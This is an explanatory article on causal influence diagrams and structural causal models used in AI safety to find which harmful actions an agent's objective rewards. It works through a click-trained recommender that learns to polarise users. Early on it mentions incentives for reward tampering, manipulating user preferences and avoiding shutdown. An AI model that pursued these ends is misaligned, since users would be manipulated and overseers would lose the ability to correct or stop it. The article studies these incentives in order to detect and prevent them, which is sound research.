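# Causal influence diagrams and decision-theoretic models of harm caused by AI agents

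## What a causal influence diagram is

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the quantity that counts as success, and whatever else affects the outcome. Its arrows show what causes what and what the agent knows when it chooses. Decision analysts began drawing influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well. Since about 2019, AI safety researchers have used causal influence diagrams to work out which actions an AI system's objective rewards and to try to find the harmful ones before the system takes them. "Agent" here means, roughly, a system that would choose differently if its actions had different consequences.

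For an open-ended task, it is hard to write down a measure of success that captures everything the designer wants, and a system that optimises the measure may do well by means nobody intended. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites the racing game Coast Runners, where an agent learned to raise its score by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of completing the track. That was harmless, but Carey also lists means that would be harmful, such as tampering with the reward function, manipulating users' preferences or avoiding shutdown. An agent can have an incentive to do any of these if it improves the measured result, even when the objective doesn't mention it.

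*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to everyday use. An algorithm recommends posts to a user, and its designers score it on clicks. They want it to match posts to the user's interests. They do not want it to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising content, but scoring it on clicks does not rule this out.

### A numerical example

A small version of that recommender, with invented figures, has most of the parts a diagram needs. The system makes one decision, D, which is whether to show a user neutral or polarising posts. The posts affect the user's opinion, O, which ends up moderate or polarised. The user then clicks or does not, and a click earns the system one point.

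| Posts shown | Chance that the user ends up polarised | Chance that a moderate user clicks | Chance that a polarised user clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Polarising | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The diagram has three nodes and three arrows: D → O, D → clicks and O → clicks. Polarised users click more on everything, but users of either opinion click slightly less often on polarising posts than on neutral ones.

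A real study would need a sharper definition of "polarised". Decision analysts check definitions with the clarity test, which Heckerman and Shachter (2013) describe in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a paper that first appeared in 1994. A variable passes if a clairvoyant who can see past, present and future could tell which state it is in. "Polarised" would pass if it were defined as a score above a given threshold on a named questionnaire a month from now, but not without such a definition.

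### Graphs and structural causal models

Without its decision-making elements, a causal influence diagram is an ordinary causal graph. It is a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. The parents of a node X are the nodes with an arrow into X, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from X by following arrows forward. Causal influence diagrams contain no cycles, but they can represent feedback, such as prices and quantities affecting each other, by unrolling the loop in time. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* does this by giving each period its own price node and its own quantity node.

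The arrows in a causal influence diagram are causal because an outside change to one node can affect that node's descendants but never its ancestors. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) takes an example from Judea Pearl's work on causality, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand makes the call more likely but doesn't change the chance of a burglary.

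Much of a graph's content is in its missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow assumes there is no effect, while drawing one only allows for an effect that may turn out to be zero. Shachter gives an example from contract bidding. For years the accepted model implicitly assumed that a company that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. This was wrong because winning an auction is itself evidence that the winner's bid was in error. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971, after studying bidding patterns that had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases.

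A graph gives only structure, and Pearl's structural causal model adds the quantities. All randomness is in background variables, and fixed functions determine everything else from them. Formally, the model is a tuple ⟨E, V, F, P⟩. V is the set of variables in the graph. E contains one background ("exogenous") variable for each variable in V, which represents whatever the model leaves out. F contains one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its parents and its background variable. P is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another. The probability of any event is the total probability of the background settings that produce it.

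Suppose first that a coin toss picks the recommender's posts. One set of functions that reproduces the table divides users into ten equally common kinds. Kind 1 ends up polarised whatever the system shows, kinds 2 to 6 only after polarising posts, and kinds 7 to 10 never. So one in ten users ends up polarised after neutral posts and six in ten after polarising ones. Clicks depend on a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 20. On neutral posts, a moderate user clicks if the number is at most 6 and a polarised user if it is at most 11. On polarising posts, the limits are 5 and 10 respectively.

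### Interventions and counterfactuals

Causal models are used to answer three kinds of question, which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call seeing, doing and imagining in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a driver may ask whether braking hard will avoid an accident or, afterwards, whether braking prevented one.

If the coin picks the posts and we see that a user is polarised, ordinary statistics gives a chance of 0.30 out of 0.35, or about 86%, that the posts were polarising. If someone instead polarises the user by other means, such as a television campaign, the user's opinion is no longer evidence about the posts, and the chance stays at 50%. This is an intervention, written do(O = polarised). It replaces the function for O with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. A softer intervention replaces the function with another function of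 the same inputs, such as one that halves the effect of the posts.

Imagining concerns a particular case that has already happened. A user saw polarising posts and became polarised; would neutral posts have left this user moderate? The calculation has three steps:

1. Use what happened to narrow down the background factors. The user must be of kinds 1 to 6, all equally likely.
2. Intervene, here by setting the posts to neutral.
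3. Run the functions again with the narrowed-down factors. Only kind 1 still ends up polarised, so the answer is yes with probability 5/6.

That answer depends on the functions as well as the table. If neutral posts polarised kind 10 instead of kind 1, and polarising posts still polarised kinds 1 to 6, every figure in the table would stay the same, but the answer would be yes with certainty. No experiment can tell the two versions apart, because nobody can show the same user both sorts of post from the same starting point. The table establishes only that the probability lies between 5/6 and 1. Carey makes the same point with two models of a lawn sprinkler, and reports the criticism that queries of this sort, which combine what happens in two incompatible worlds, depend on assumptions that experimental data cannot test even in principle. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014) goes further, finding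 causal reasoning simpler and easier to understand without ingredients such as deterministic functions. His objection has some force here, because several definitions of incentive and harm are counterfactual, and anyone who wants numbers from them has to assume something about the functions.

Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, how often would users click on neutral posts if they had the opinions that polarising posts would have given them? In the example the answer is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.45. This is higher than the click rate from any real choice, because in reality the posts that shape users' opinions are also the ones they are shown to click on. Nesting isolates the effect of a decision along one route through the graph, here the route through opinion.

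### Decisions, utilities and information links

A causal influence diagram sorts the nodes of such a graph into three types. Decision nodes, which most authors draw as rectangles, are the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, hold the numbers whose sum the agent maximises. The remaining variables are called chance nodes or structure nodes. In the recommender example, D is the decision node, clicks is the utility node and O is the only chance node. Authors differ on whether arrows may lead out of a utility node. Everitt and colleagues forbid such arrows in *Agent Incentives*. A paper Everitt co-wrote two years earlier allowed them, because banning them makes some sequential problems awkward to draw.

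Unlike the other arrows, an arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent sees that variable before it chooses. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The best recommendation depends on how physically active the person is. The system cannot measure this, but it can read the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, physical activity has arrows to fitness and to the step count, but only the step count has an arrow into the decision, which shows that the system relies on a proxy.

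An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. The fitness system's policy assigns a recommendation to every possible step count, and may be partly random. In the recommender, no arrows point into D, so a policy is just a choice between the two types of post, or a probability distribution over them.

Deciding where to put the utility nodes can be hard when the decision-maker is human, because people's preferences do not divide neatly into additive parts. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using the causal graph as a guide. Under this proposal, once the direct effects of an act are known, facts that are not among the act's causes should make no further difference to its value. For example, if a doctor already takes as given whether an antibiotic will relieve the symptoms and whether the patient will have an adverse reaction, a risk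 factor for the reaction is no longer relevant to the value of prescribing the drug. Vassend derives from this condition an algorithm for constructing influence diagrams. Placing the utility nodes is often easier for a trained system, because the designer wrote down the training objective.

### The formal model, and the solution of the example

The structural causal influence model puts these pieces together. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define it as a tuple M = ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, where

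- G is a causal influence diagram in which each variable has finitely many possible values, and the utilities are real numbers;
- E contains one background variable for each node;
- F contains one function for each node *except the decisions*, computing its value from its parents and its background variable;
- P is a probability distribution that makes the background variables independent of one another.

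The only difference from a structural causal model is that F has no function for the decision. A policy π supplies one, mapping the values of the decision's parents and a background variable, which provides any randomness, to one of the available choices. Adding π to F gives a complete structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. Each policy yields a different model, from which one can compute the policy's expected total utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total utility.

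In the recommender the comparison is short:

- neutral posts: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.325 expected clicks
- polarising posts: 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.400 expected clicks

A policy that shows polarising posts with probability q gets 0.325 + 0.075q, which is highest at q = 1, so the only optimal policy is to show polarising posts every time. Any given user, moderate or polarised, is less likely to click on these posts, but showing them changes who is reading, and this more than makes up for the lost clicks.

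The result depends on the numbers as well as on the arrows. If polarising posts changed the opinions of only 20% of users, they would earn 0.30 expected clicks, fewer than the neutral posts. They earn more than the neutral posts only when that share is above 30%. The graph is the same in all these cases. It can show that an agent could profit by influencing the user's opinion, but finding out whether the agent does requires the model, which includes the numbers. The calculation also assumes that training has produced the best policy, which no diagram can establish.

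### From decision analysis to trained systems

Sewall Wright, in the 1920s, and I. J. Good are usually credited with the idea of using a directed graph to break up a probability distribution. According to Shachter, the first full descriptions of influence diagrams came from a 1976 report by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice, and from Howard and Matheson's later work. SRI International published the report under a contract with the US defence research agency DARPA, and *Influence Diagrams*, the article that gave the method its name, cites it. Before then, analysts used decision trees, which need a separate branch for every combination of events. According to *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the advantage of an influence diagram is that it shows both the order of the decisions and the information behind each one in a single picture.

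For about a decade, analysts used the diagrams mainly to draw out and organise what a client knew. Methods for solving the diagrams directly came later. *DAVID* (Shachter, 2013), a reprint of a paper from the 1980s, presents a Macintosh program that solves them by removing nodes and reversing arrows one step at a time. The test case is an oil prospector deciding whether to drill. To find out what knowing the amount of oil beforehand would be worth, the user adds an arrow from the amount of oil to the drilling decision.

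Accounts differ on how much influence diagrams mattered to artificial intelligence. Pearl's 2005 note, *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, calls their effect on automated reasoning research only "mild", because the original diagrams lacked the formal underpinning that his own belief networks had from the start. *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, from the same journal, calls Howard and Matheson's impact on the field substantial, counting indirect influences as well. The two assessments are closer than they sound, because Pearl was writing specifically about automated reasoning.

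The version now common in AI safety took shape over the following years. In 2002 Dawid described the functional influence diagram, in which every node except the decisions has a function. It is now called the structural causal influence model, though Dawid himself prefers to do without the functions. Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents in 2003. Game theorists already used game trees to model several agents, but Carey points out that a variable may exist on only some branches of a game tree, in which case the effect of intervening on it may be undefined.

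The purpose changed with the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind. Until then, the reader of an influence diagram was normally the decision-maker or an adviser. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues say they "invert the perspective". The reader is now an outsider who wants to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for some objective. The mathematics hardly changes, but more depends on the diagram, because an adviser can ask clients what they know and want, whereas the designer of a trained system has to infer how it will behave. Carey suggests that the framework may nonetheless suit AI systems better than people, insofar as designers train these systems on objectives that can be written out in full.

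Researchers still use this formalism. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the structural causal influence model and its multi-agent counterpart.

### Why the arrows must be causal

The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram, apart from the information links, record which variables are statistically dependent on which, so not all of them need be causal. This is often enough for choosing well. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, the chance of winning is one half whether one bets heads or tails. The bet and the win are then statistically independent, so the diagram needs no arrow between them, even though the bet affects whether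 one wins.

They responded with a stricter diagram, which they named the "causal influence diagram". In it, once the values of a node's parents are given, the node has the same value whatever the decision-maker does. This fixes the coin example, but it covers only the effects of decisions and reveals little about how the other variables affect each other. That is too weak for predicting incentives, so the term now has a stronger sense, in which every arrow except the information links represents a causal relationship.

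An appendix to Carey's thesis has a minimal example of the difference. A decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies it, and the utility is W + D. A second diagram has no arrow from W to the utility, which is instead 2 × D. The two diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy, and both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's condition. But if someone holds W at 0 while the agent chooses 1, the utility is 1 in the first diagram and 2 in the second. Only the first diagram shows that the agent gains utility through W.

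The recommender can go wrong in the same way. Suppose clicks affect opinions, and not the other way round, because people who click go on to read the whole post and reading it polarises them. The arrow now points from clicks to O. Authors who allow no arrows out of utility nodes can make clicks an ordinary node and add a utility node that copies it. Let polarising posts draw clicks 40% of the time, and let 75% of those who click and 50% of those who do not end up polarised. Let neutral posts draw clicks 32.5% of the time and polarise about 17% of those who click and 7% of the rest. The original table implies these same proportions, so a company with unlimited logs of posts, final opinions and clicks could not tell from them which diagram was right.

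In both versions the best policy is to show polarising posts, but the reasons differ, and so does the fix. Suppose the company could keep its users moderate whatever they see. If opinions drive clicks, neutral posts would then earn 0.30 expected clicks and polarising ones 0.25, so an optimal system would switch to neutral posts. If clicks drive opinions, neutral posts would still earn 0.325 and polarising ones 0.40, so the system would keep showing polarising posts. To find out which version is true, the company would have to change some users' opinions by other means and count their clicks, or measure opinions after users see a post but before they click.

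## Drawing the diagram for a real system

For a real system, unlike the recommender example, the modeller has to work out the diagram and the numbers. A mistake at this stage carries over into every incentive or harm computed later. The modeller chooses the question, lists the variables, picks out the decision and utility variables, draws the arrows and marks what the system observes. The modeller often has to return to earlier steps after working on later ones.

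### The question and the variables

Which variables to include depends on the question the diagram is meant to answer. A company can leave out its users' opinions if it only wants to forecast clicks, because including them doesn't change the expected clicks from each type of post. It needs a node for opinion if it wants to know whether its system profits by polarising people.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives some rules for choosing variables. Each variable should represent something the modeller cares about, either because the agent can use it to influence something or because it is valuable in itself. It should be clear how to measure it and how to set it from outside. Its values should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. For example, "moderate" and "polarised" should not be separate yes-or-no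 variables, because nobody could set both to yes.

The modeller also has to choose how finely to divide the variables. Opinion could be one node, or one node per political topic per week. Coarse variables need fewer numbers and make the diagram easier to read, but they can hide routes of influence that finer variables would show.

The choice of variables can change which nodes count as decisions. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because somebody chose to make that kind of thermometer. If it leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. Kenton and colleagues regard all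 three descriptions as reasonable.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) similarly try to determine when a group of agents counts as a single collective agent by asking whether one can view its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

### The decision and the utility

The decision node can stand for one action or for the agent's whole policy. If it stands for an action, the information links are easy to interpret, because they show what the agent sees when it acts. Drawing the policy makes sense when others respond to the policy itself, as when a shop's competitors know that it will match any price cut. Mixing the two causes confusion. In 2021 Langlois and Everitt modelled agents whose actions a human can override, and drew the policy as a decision with an information link from the override. The agent sees only the current state when it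 acts, though its policy may reflect how overriding generally works, so a reader could wrongly conclude from the link that the agent sees each override before acting. Kenton and colleagues redraw the case with actions as decisions and move the policies to a separate layer of the diagram.

The utility is usually either the reward used in training or a goal inferred from the system's behaviour. The training reward is suitable for analysing which behaviour an objective rewards. It may not predict what the trained system will do in unfamiliar conditions, because the system may have learned to pursue something else that correlated with the reward during training. An inferred goal is more relevant to that prediction but less certain, since many goals can fit the same behaviour.

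If a diagram leaves out the true utility, the causes of that utility look like goals instead. If the recommender's diagram had no node for clicks, polarising users would appear to be the system's goal, when it is only a way of getting clicks.

### The arrows and the observations

The modeller draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while everything else in the diagram stayed fixed. Evidence for this may come from an experiment, from knowledge of the subject or, for software, from the code.

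Information links show what information is available to the system when it makes a decision. If the modeller knows a user's opinion from a survey that the recommender never receives, the diagram has no arrow from opinion to the decision. Engineers can often identify these links from a list of the system's inputs.

### What makes something an agent

All this assumes that the system makes decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it on learning that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

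Under an earlier definition, from Orseau and colleagues in 2018, a system is an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this fails for very simple choices, because a single yes-or-no action can't be described any more briefly. The definition also depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

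The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice or the placing of the cheese.

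| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Expected utility of choosing right | Expected utility of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A mouse seeking the cheese switches sides in the second and third rows. It has no reason to switch in the last row, so an experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the mouse does not care where the cheese is. The mouse must also be able to learn about the change, for instance over many trials. If someone moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse's failure to respond is not evidence about its goals.

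### Mechanism variables

To put this test into a diagram, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of nodes, with one mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. The mechanism variable represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for finding the cheese is the rule for placing the cheese, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy.

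An experimenter can now intervene in two ways. Pushing the mouse to the left on one trial changes its position but not the ice, and the mouse cannot prepare for the push. Changing the ice on every trial changes the mechanism, and the mouse can learn to adapt.

Arrows between mechanism variables show this adaptation. The mouse's policy has incoming arrows from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese's placement. Such arrows are unusual in causal modelling, where researchers commonly assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For example, the law relating altitude to temperature stays the same from one country to the next.

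The two arrows differ in an important way, because the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means. An experiment can bring this out. If the experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Nothing in the diagram lies beyond the cheese, so there is no further effect to remove, and the mouse adapts to the placing of the cheese as long as its own choice makes a difference. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism to another *terminal* if it passes two checks:

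- the response persists when the variable that prompts it no longer affects anything else;
- the response disappears when the variable that responds no longer affects anything else.

Only the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's policy passes both.

### From experiments to diagrams and back

Three algorithms connect these experiments to causal influence diagrams and to their multi-agent version, causal games:

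1. *Mechanised causal graph discovery* starts from experimental results. For each pair of variables, mechanisms included, it holds everything else fixed, varies one and draws an arrow if the other's probabilities change. It then uses the two checks to find the terminal arrows.
2. *Agency identification* turns the result into an ordinary diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.
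3. *Mechanism identification* works in the other direction. From a finished diagram it derives which mechanisms each policy should respond to, and so which experiments ought to change the agent's behaviour.

For the recommender, an experiment means retraining the system on different users, probably simulated ones. If polarising posts change the opinions of only 20% of the new users, neutral posts get more clicks and a well-trained system switches to them, so the diagram gets an arrow from the opinion mechanism to the policy. If clicks were random, regardless of what users saw or thought, responding to how posts affect opinion would not increase clicks, so that arrow is not terminal. The algorithms would label the posts a decision, clicks a utility and opinion a chance node, as in the original diagram.

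Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- each agent's decisions and utilities are connected to one another but not to those of other agents;
- agents choose optimally after every intervention;
- they break ties in a fixed order;
- only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

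These conditions are hard to meet. Training rarely guarantees an optimal policy, and experimenters cannot change real users' psychology at will. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds the decisions, but it may also report some that do not exist. It therefore seems most useful in simulations, where experiments are easy to run, or as a thought experiment in which the modeller must say what would happen if the system were trained under different conditions.

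### Frozen policies and training processes

The test gives different results for a finished system and for the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

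They say the same about most reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the learned policy generally is not, because it no longer changes after training. If users become harder to influence after the recommender's policy is frozen, so that polarising posts change only 20% of opinions, the recommender will keep showing polarising posts even though neutral ones now earn more reward.

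A policy that fails the test can still do harm, since the frozen recommender still polarises one user in five.

Neutral posts polarise half that share. The diagram of the training process helps explain how such a policy arose, but it does not show how the policy will respond to conditions absent from training.

Language-model agents complicate this distinction. *Discovering Agents* does not discuss them, so what follows is an inference from its definition. A model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, but its behaviour can still change. Suppose a coding agent avoids a delete command, then learns from an error message that the command only moves files to an archive, and starts using it. The agent has adapted to a change in what its actions do, without retraining.

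Whether the agent's policy has changed during a conversation depends on how the diagram is drawn. If the whole conversation counts as an observation, the policy, which maps conversations to actions, has not changed. If the diagram covers only the later actions, and the earlier messages count as the agent's way of learning about its environment, the policy for those later actions has changed. Kenton and colleagues treat a simpler learner in this second way in an appendix. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward, and its policy in round two depends on what happened in round one. Merging the rounds into one diagram gives an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the learner's policy.

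By the same reasoning, a language model with fixed weights could pass the test within a conversation. Its utility there might be the user's request rather than the training reward, so a modeller may need separate diagrams for training and for the conversation. A failed test would be hard to interpret because the model may have misunderstood the message about the change.

### How wrong diagrams arise

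A diagram can look reasonable and still lead to the wrong conclusion about incentives. For example, Kenton and colleagues re-analyse a proposed repair of the recommender from *Agent Incentives*, which shares an author, Everitt, with their paper. The repair scores the system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. In the diagram, no path leads from the posts through the user's changed opinion to the score, so *Agent Incentives* concluded that the system had no incentive to change opinions.

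That conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If the company trains it on past clicks, a change in how users react to posts changes the data, then the predictions, and then the recommender's policy. The system is then adapting to how it can influence people, which is what the test looks for. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a user model built in a way that avoids this chain. The ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, and only the mechanism layer differs. An experimenter could look for the error by changing how simulated users react, retraining both the user model and the recommender, and checking whether the recommendations change.

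Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive tests based on the graph alone are reliable only if non-decision mechanisms do not respond to other mechanisms. They think this assumption is often reasonable, but the modeller has to check it.

Another case is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. A component called the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could plausibly draw the critic as the only agent, scored on the accuracy of its estimates. In that diagram neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its score, so the standard analysis finds no incentive to influence them, even though the system as a whole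 does influence them.

The algorithms expose the mistake by identifying the actor as an agent too. The actor's score is the critic's estimate for the action it picks, and its policy responds to changes in how that score depends on the action. The critic responds to changes in how the environment works, but the actor responds to them only through the critic, so its policy stays the same if the critic's policy is held fixed. An analysis designed for one agent cannot capture influence that the two exert together. A coarser diagram that treats them as a single agent works better here because it does show the incentive to influence the state and the reward.

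The method itself also makes mistakes when its first assumption fails. If a robot and a human share a utility, agency identification merges them into one agent, even if only the human knows what the human prefers. It can also miss an agent when two agents each make a choice that directly affects only the other's utility. One of them may still gain from its policy because the other responds to it, as with a threat or a promise, but the algorithm labels that agent's decision a chance node. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

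### Arrows suggested by a language model

Because experiments are expensive, people building a diagram may ask a language model which arrows to draw. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that its answers are not causal evidence. A suggested arrow may reflect the data, common beliefs in the training text, the wording of the prompt or an invented explanation, and these are hard to tell apart once the graph exists. They also warn against small changes that make the graph easier to read, such as dropping a variable without saying so or turning an ambiguous line into an arrow.

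They support their case with argument and a worked example and do not measure error rates, but the recommender shows why the concern is reasonable. We can't tell from its logs whether opinions drive clicks or clicks drive opinions, so a language model that picks one direction must be relying on something else, most likely what people have written about polarisation.

Zheng and colleagues think language models can still flag missing data, explain what each method assumes, run the algorithm the user has chosen and help interpret its output. The models can also suggest assumptions, provided that a person approves each one and its source is recorded.

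### Repeated decisions

Many systems decide repeatedly, and each decision changes the situation for the next. Drawing every period separately soon becomes unwieldy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* shows how to draw one period and reuse it. Its basic unit, the structural causal decision model, extends a structural causal influence model with limits on the available actions, such as a budget, and open inputs, whose values the model leaves unspecified. Two models can join at shared variables, which form a bridge. To get a repeated process, the modeller specifies which variable at the end of each period supplies each input to the next, and adds a discount variable that sets how much later periods count.

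The paper's examples come from economics. A consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and savings link the two. One can solve the second period for every level of savings, then use the results to solve the first. If spending in the first period also creates a habit that makes later spending less satisfying, the second-period solution has to account for earlier spending as well as savings.

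With 100 possible policies in each part and 10 possible values of the bridge, solving the parts separately takes about 1,100 evaluations instead of 10,000. The paper shows that a sufficient condition for doing this is that the bridge variables carry no further information about later utility once the later decisions and what the agent observed when making them are known. If the recommender chose posts every week, the user's opinion at the end of one week would be the bridge to the next. The condition holds if the system observes that opinion, but fails otherwise because the opinion still affects next week's clicks.

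The framework also makes memory part of the model. The partially observable Markov decision process is the standard model of repeated decisions with hidden information. Methods for solving it usually assume that the agent keeps track of everything relevant it has seen.

In a structural causal decision process, the agent has only the memory that the modeller draws in the diagram. In one example, the agent can pay for a more accurate memory, much as a firm pays for data storage, and must decide how much to spend. So far the framework covers only a single agent, and the paper does not apply it to a trained AI system.

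### Computing with a finished diagram

Once the diagram is drawn, software can do much of the analysis. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a free Python library for this. The user lists the arrows and marks which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. If the user also adds probabilities, the library computes optimal policies, expected utilities, the effects of interventions and the value of information.

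For diagrams with a single decision, it can also work from the arrows alone. It lists the variables the agent might gain from observing, those its decision might need to respond to, those it might gain from controlling if it could, and those it might gain from influencing through its decision. The last two lists can differ. For example, if the recommender's diagram has separate nodes for the user's original and later opinions, the system could gain from controlling either, but its posts can influence only the later one.

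For diagrams with several agents, PyCID finds Nash equilibria, combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. It can also pick out the equilibria that do not depend on threats an agent would never carry out. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page, for version 0.8.2, also lists equilibria in which agents choose at random, but still describes the incentive tests as covering diagrams with one decision. In 2021 Fox and colleagues listed support for structural causal models as future work. The library would need this support to measure the size of response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

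PyCID does not check whether the arrows are right. Someone who entered the actor-critic diagram with the critic as its only agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its reward.

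## Finding which information an optimal agent responds to

PyCID lists the variables an agent might benefit from observing or have to respond to by checking whether one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. The recommender sees nothing before it chooses, so a better example is Everitt and colleagues' university, which predicts applicants' grades.

The university's model sees each applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. In this hypothetical group of students, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The diagram has three strands:

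- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The arrows into the predicted grade are information links. The university wants accurate predictions, but does not want the model to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender.

### d-separation

A path is any route between two nodes along the arrows, whichever way they point. Whether information can travel along a path depends on which variables are already known. There are three patterns:

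- **Chain**, as in race → high school → education. Race is evidence about education, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the school.
- **Fork**, as in step count ← physical activity → fitness. The step count is evidence about fitness only because activity affects both, so it adds nothing for someone who knows how active the person is.
- **Collider**, as in burglar → alarm ← earthquake. The two causes are unrelated until somebody learns that the alarm went off. News of an earthquake then makes a burglary less likely. A call from the security company has a similar effect, because the alarm causes the call.

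A set of known variables Z *blocks* a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z. Z *d-separates* X from Y, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z, whatever the probabilities in the model. If Z leaves a path open, X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one model with that graph and, as Carey notes, in almost all of them.

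### Requisite observations and value of information

An observation X of a decision D is *nonrequisite* if D and its other observations d-separate X from every utility downstream of D. In symbols, X ⊥ **U**ᴰ | (**Pa**ᴰ ∪ {D}) \ {X}, where **Pa**ᴰ is the set of D's observations and **U**ᴰ is the set of those utilities. Any other observation is *requisite*.

Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first goes through the predicted grade, which is known and blocks it. The second is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it lets information through, but the high school is a fork that is also known, so it blocks the path. The high school is requisite because it has a path to accuracy through education and grade, neither of which is known.

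The graph does not show how much knowing the school improves the predictions. Suppose half the students come from each of two schools, where the chances of a good grade are 0.8 and 0.4. The model predicts "good" or "bad" and scores one point if it is right. If it observes the school, it should predict "good" for the stronger school and "bad" for the weaker one. Its expected scores are then 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Without the school, it should predict "good" for everyone, for an expected score of 0.6. The school's value of information is the difference, 0.1. An observation is *material* if its value of information is positive, meaning that removing it lowers the best attainable expected utility.

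A variable the agent does not see can also have value of information. This value is how much the best expected utility rises when an information link is added from the variable to the decision. For example, seeing the actual grade in advance would raise accuracy from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 0.3. The variable must not be a descendant of the decision, because the new link would then create a cycle. The graphical test is whether the variable is requisite once the link is added.

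An observation can be valuable even if it has no effect on the utility. Suppose an agent must guess how a hidden coin landed, and a light comes on if that coin matches a second one. Neither the light nor the second coin helps alone, but together they give the answer. If the agent already sees the light, also seeing the second coin raises the chance of a correct guess from one half to one, so that observation is worth 0.5. The light is a collider between the two coins, and observing it opens the path between them.

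### Response incentives

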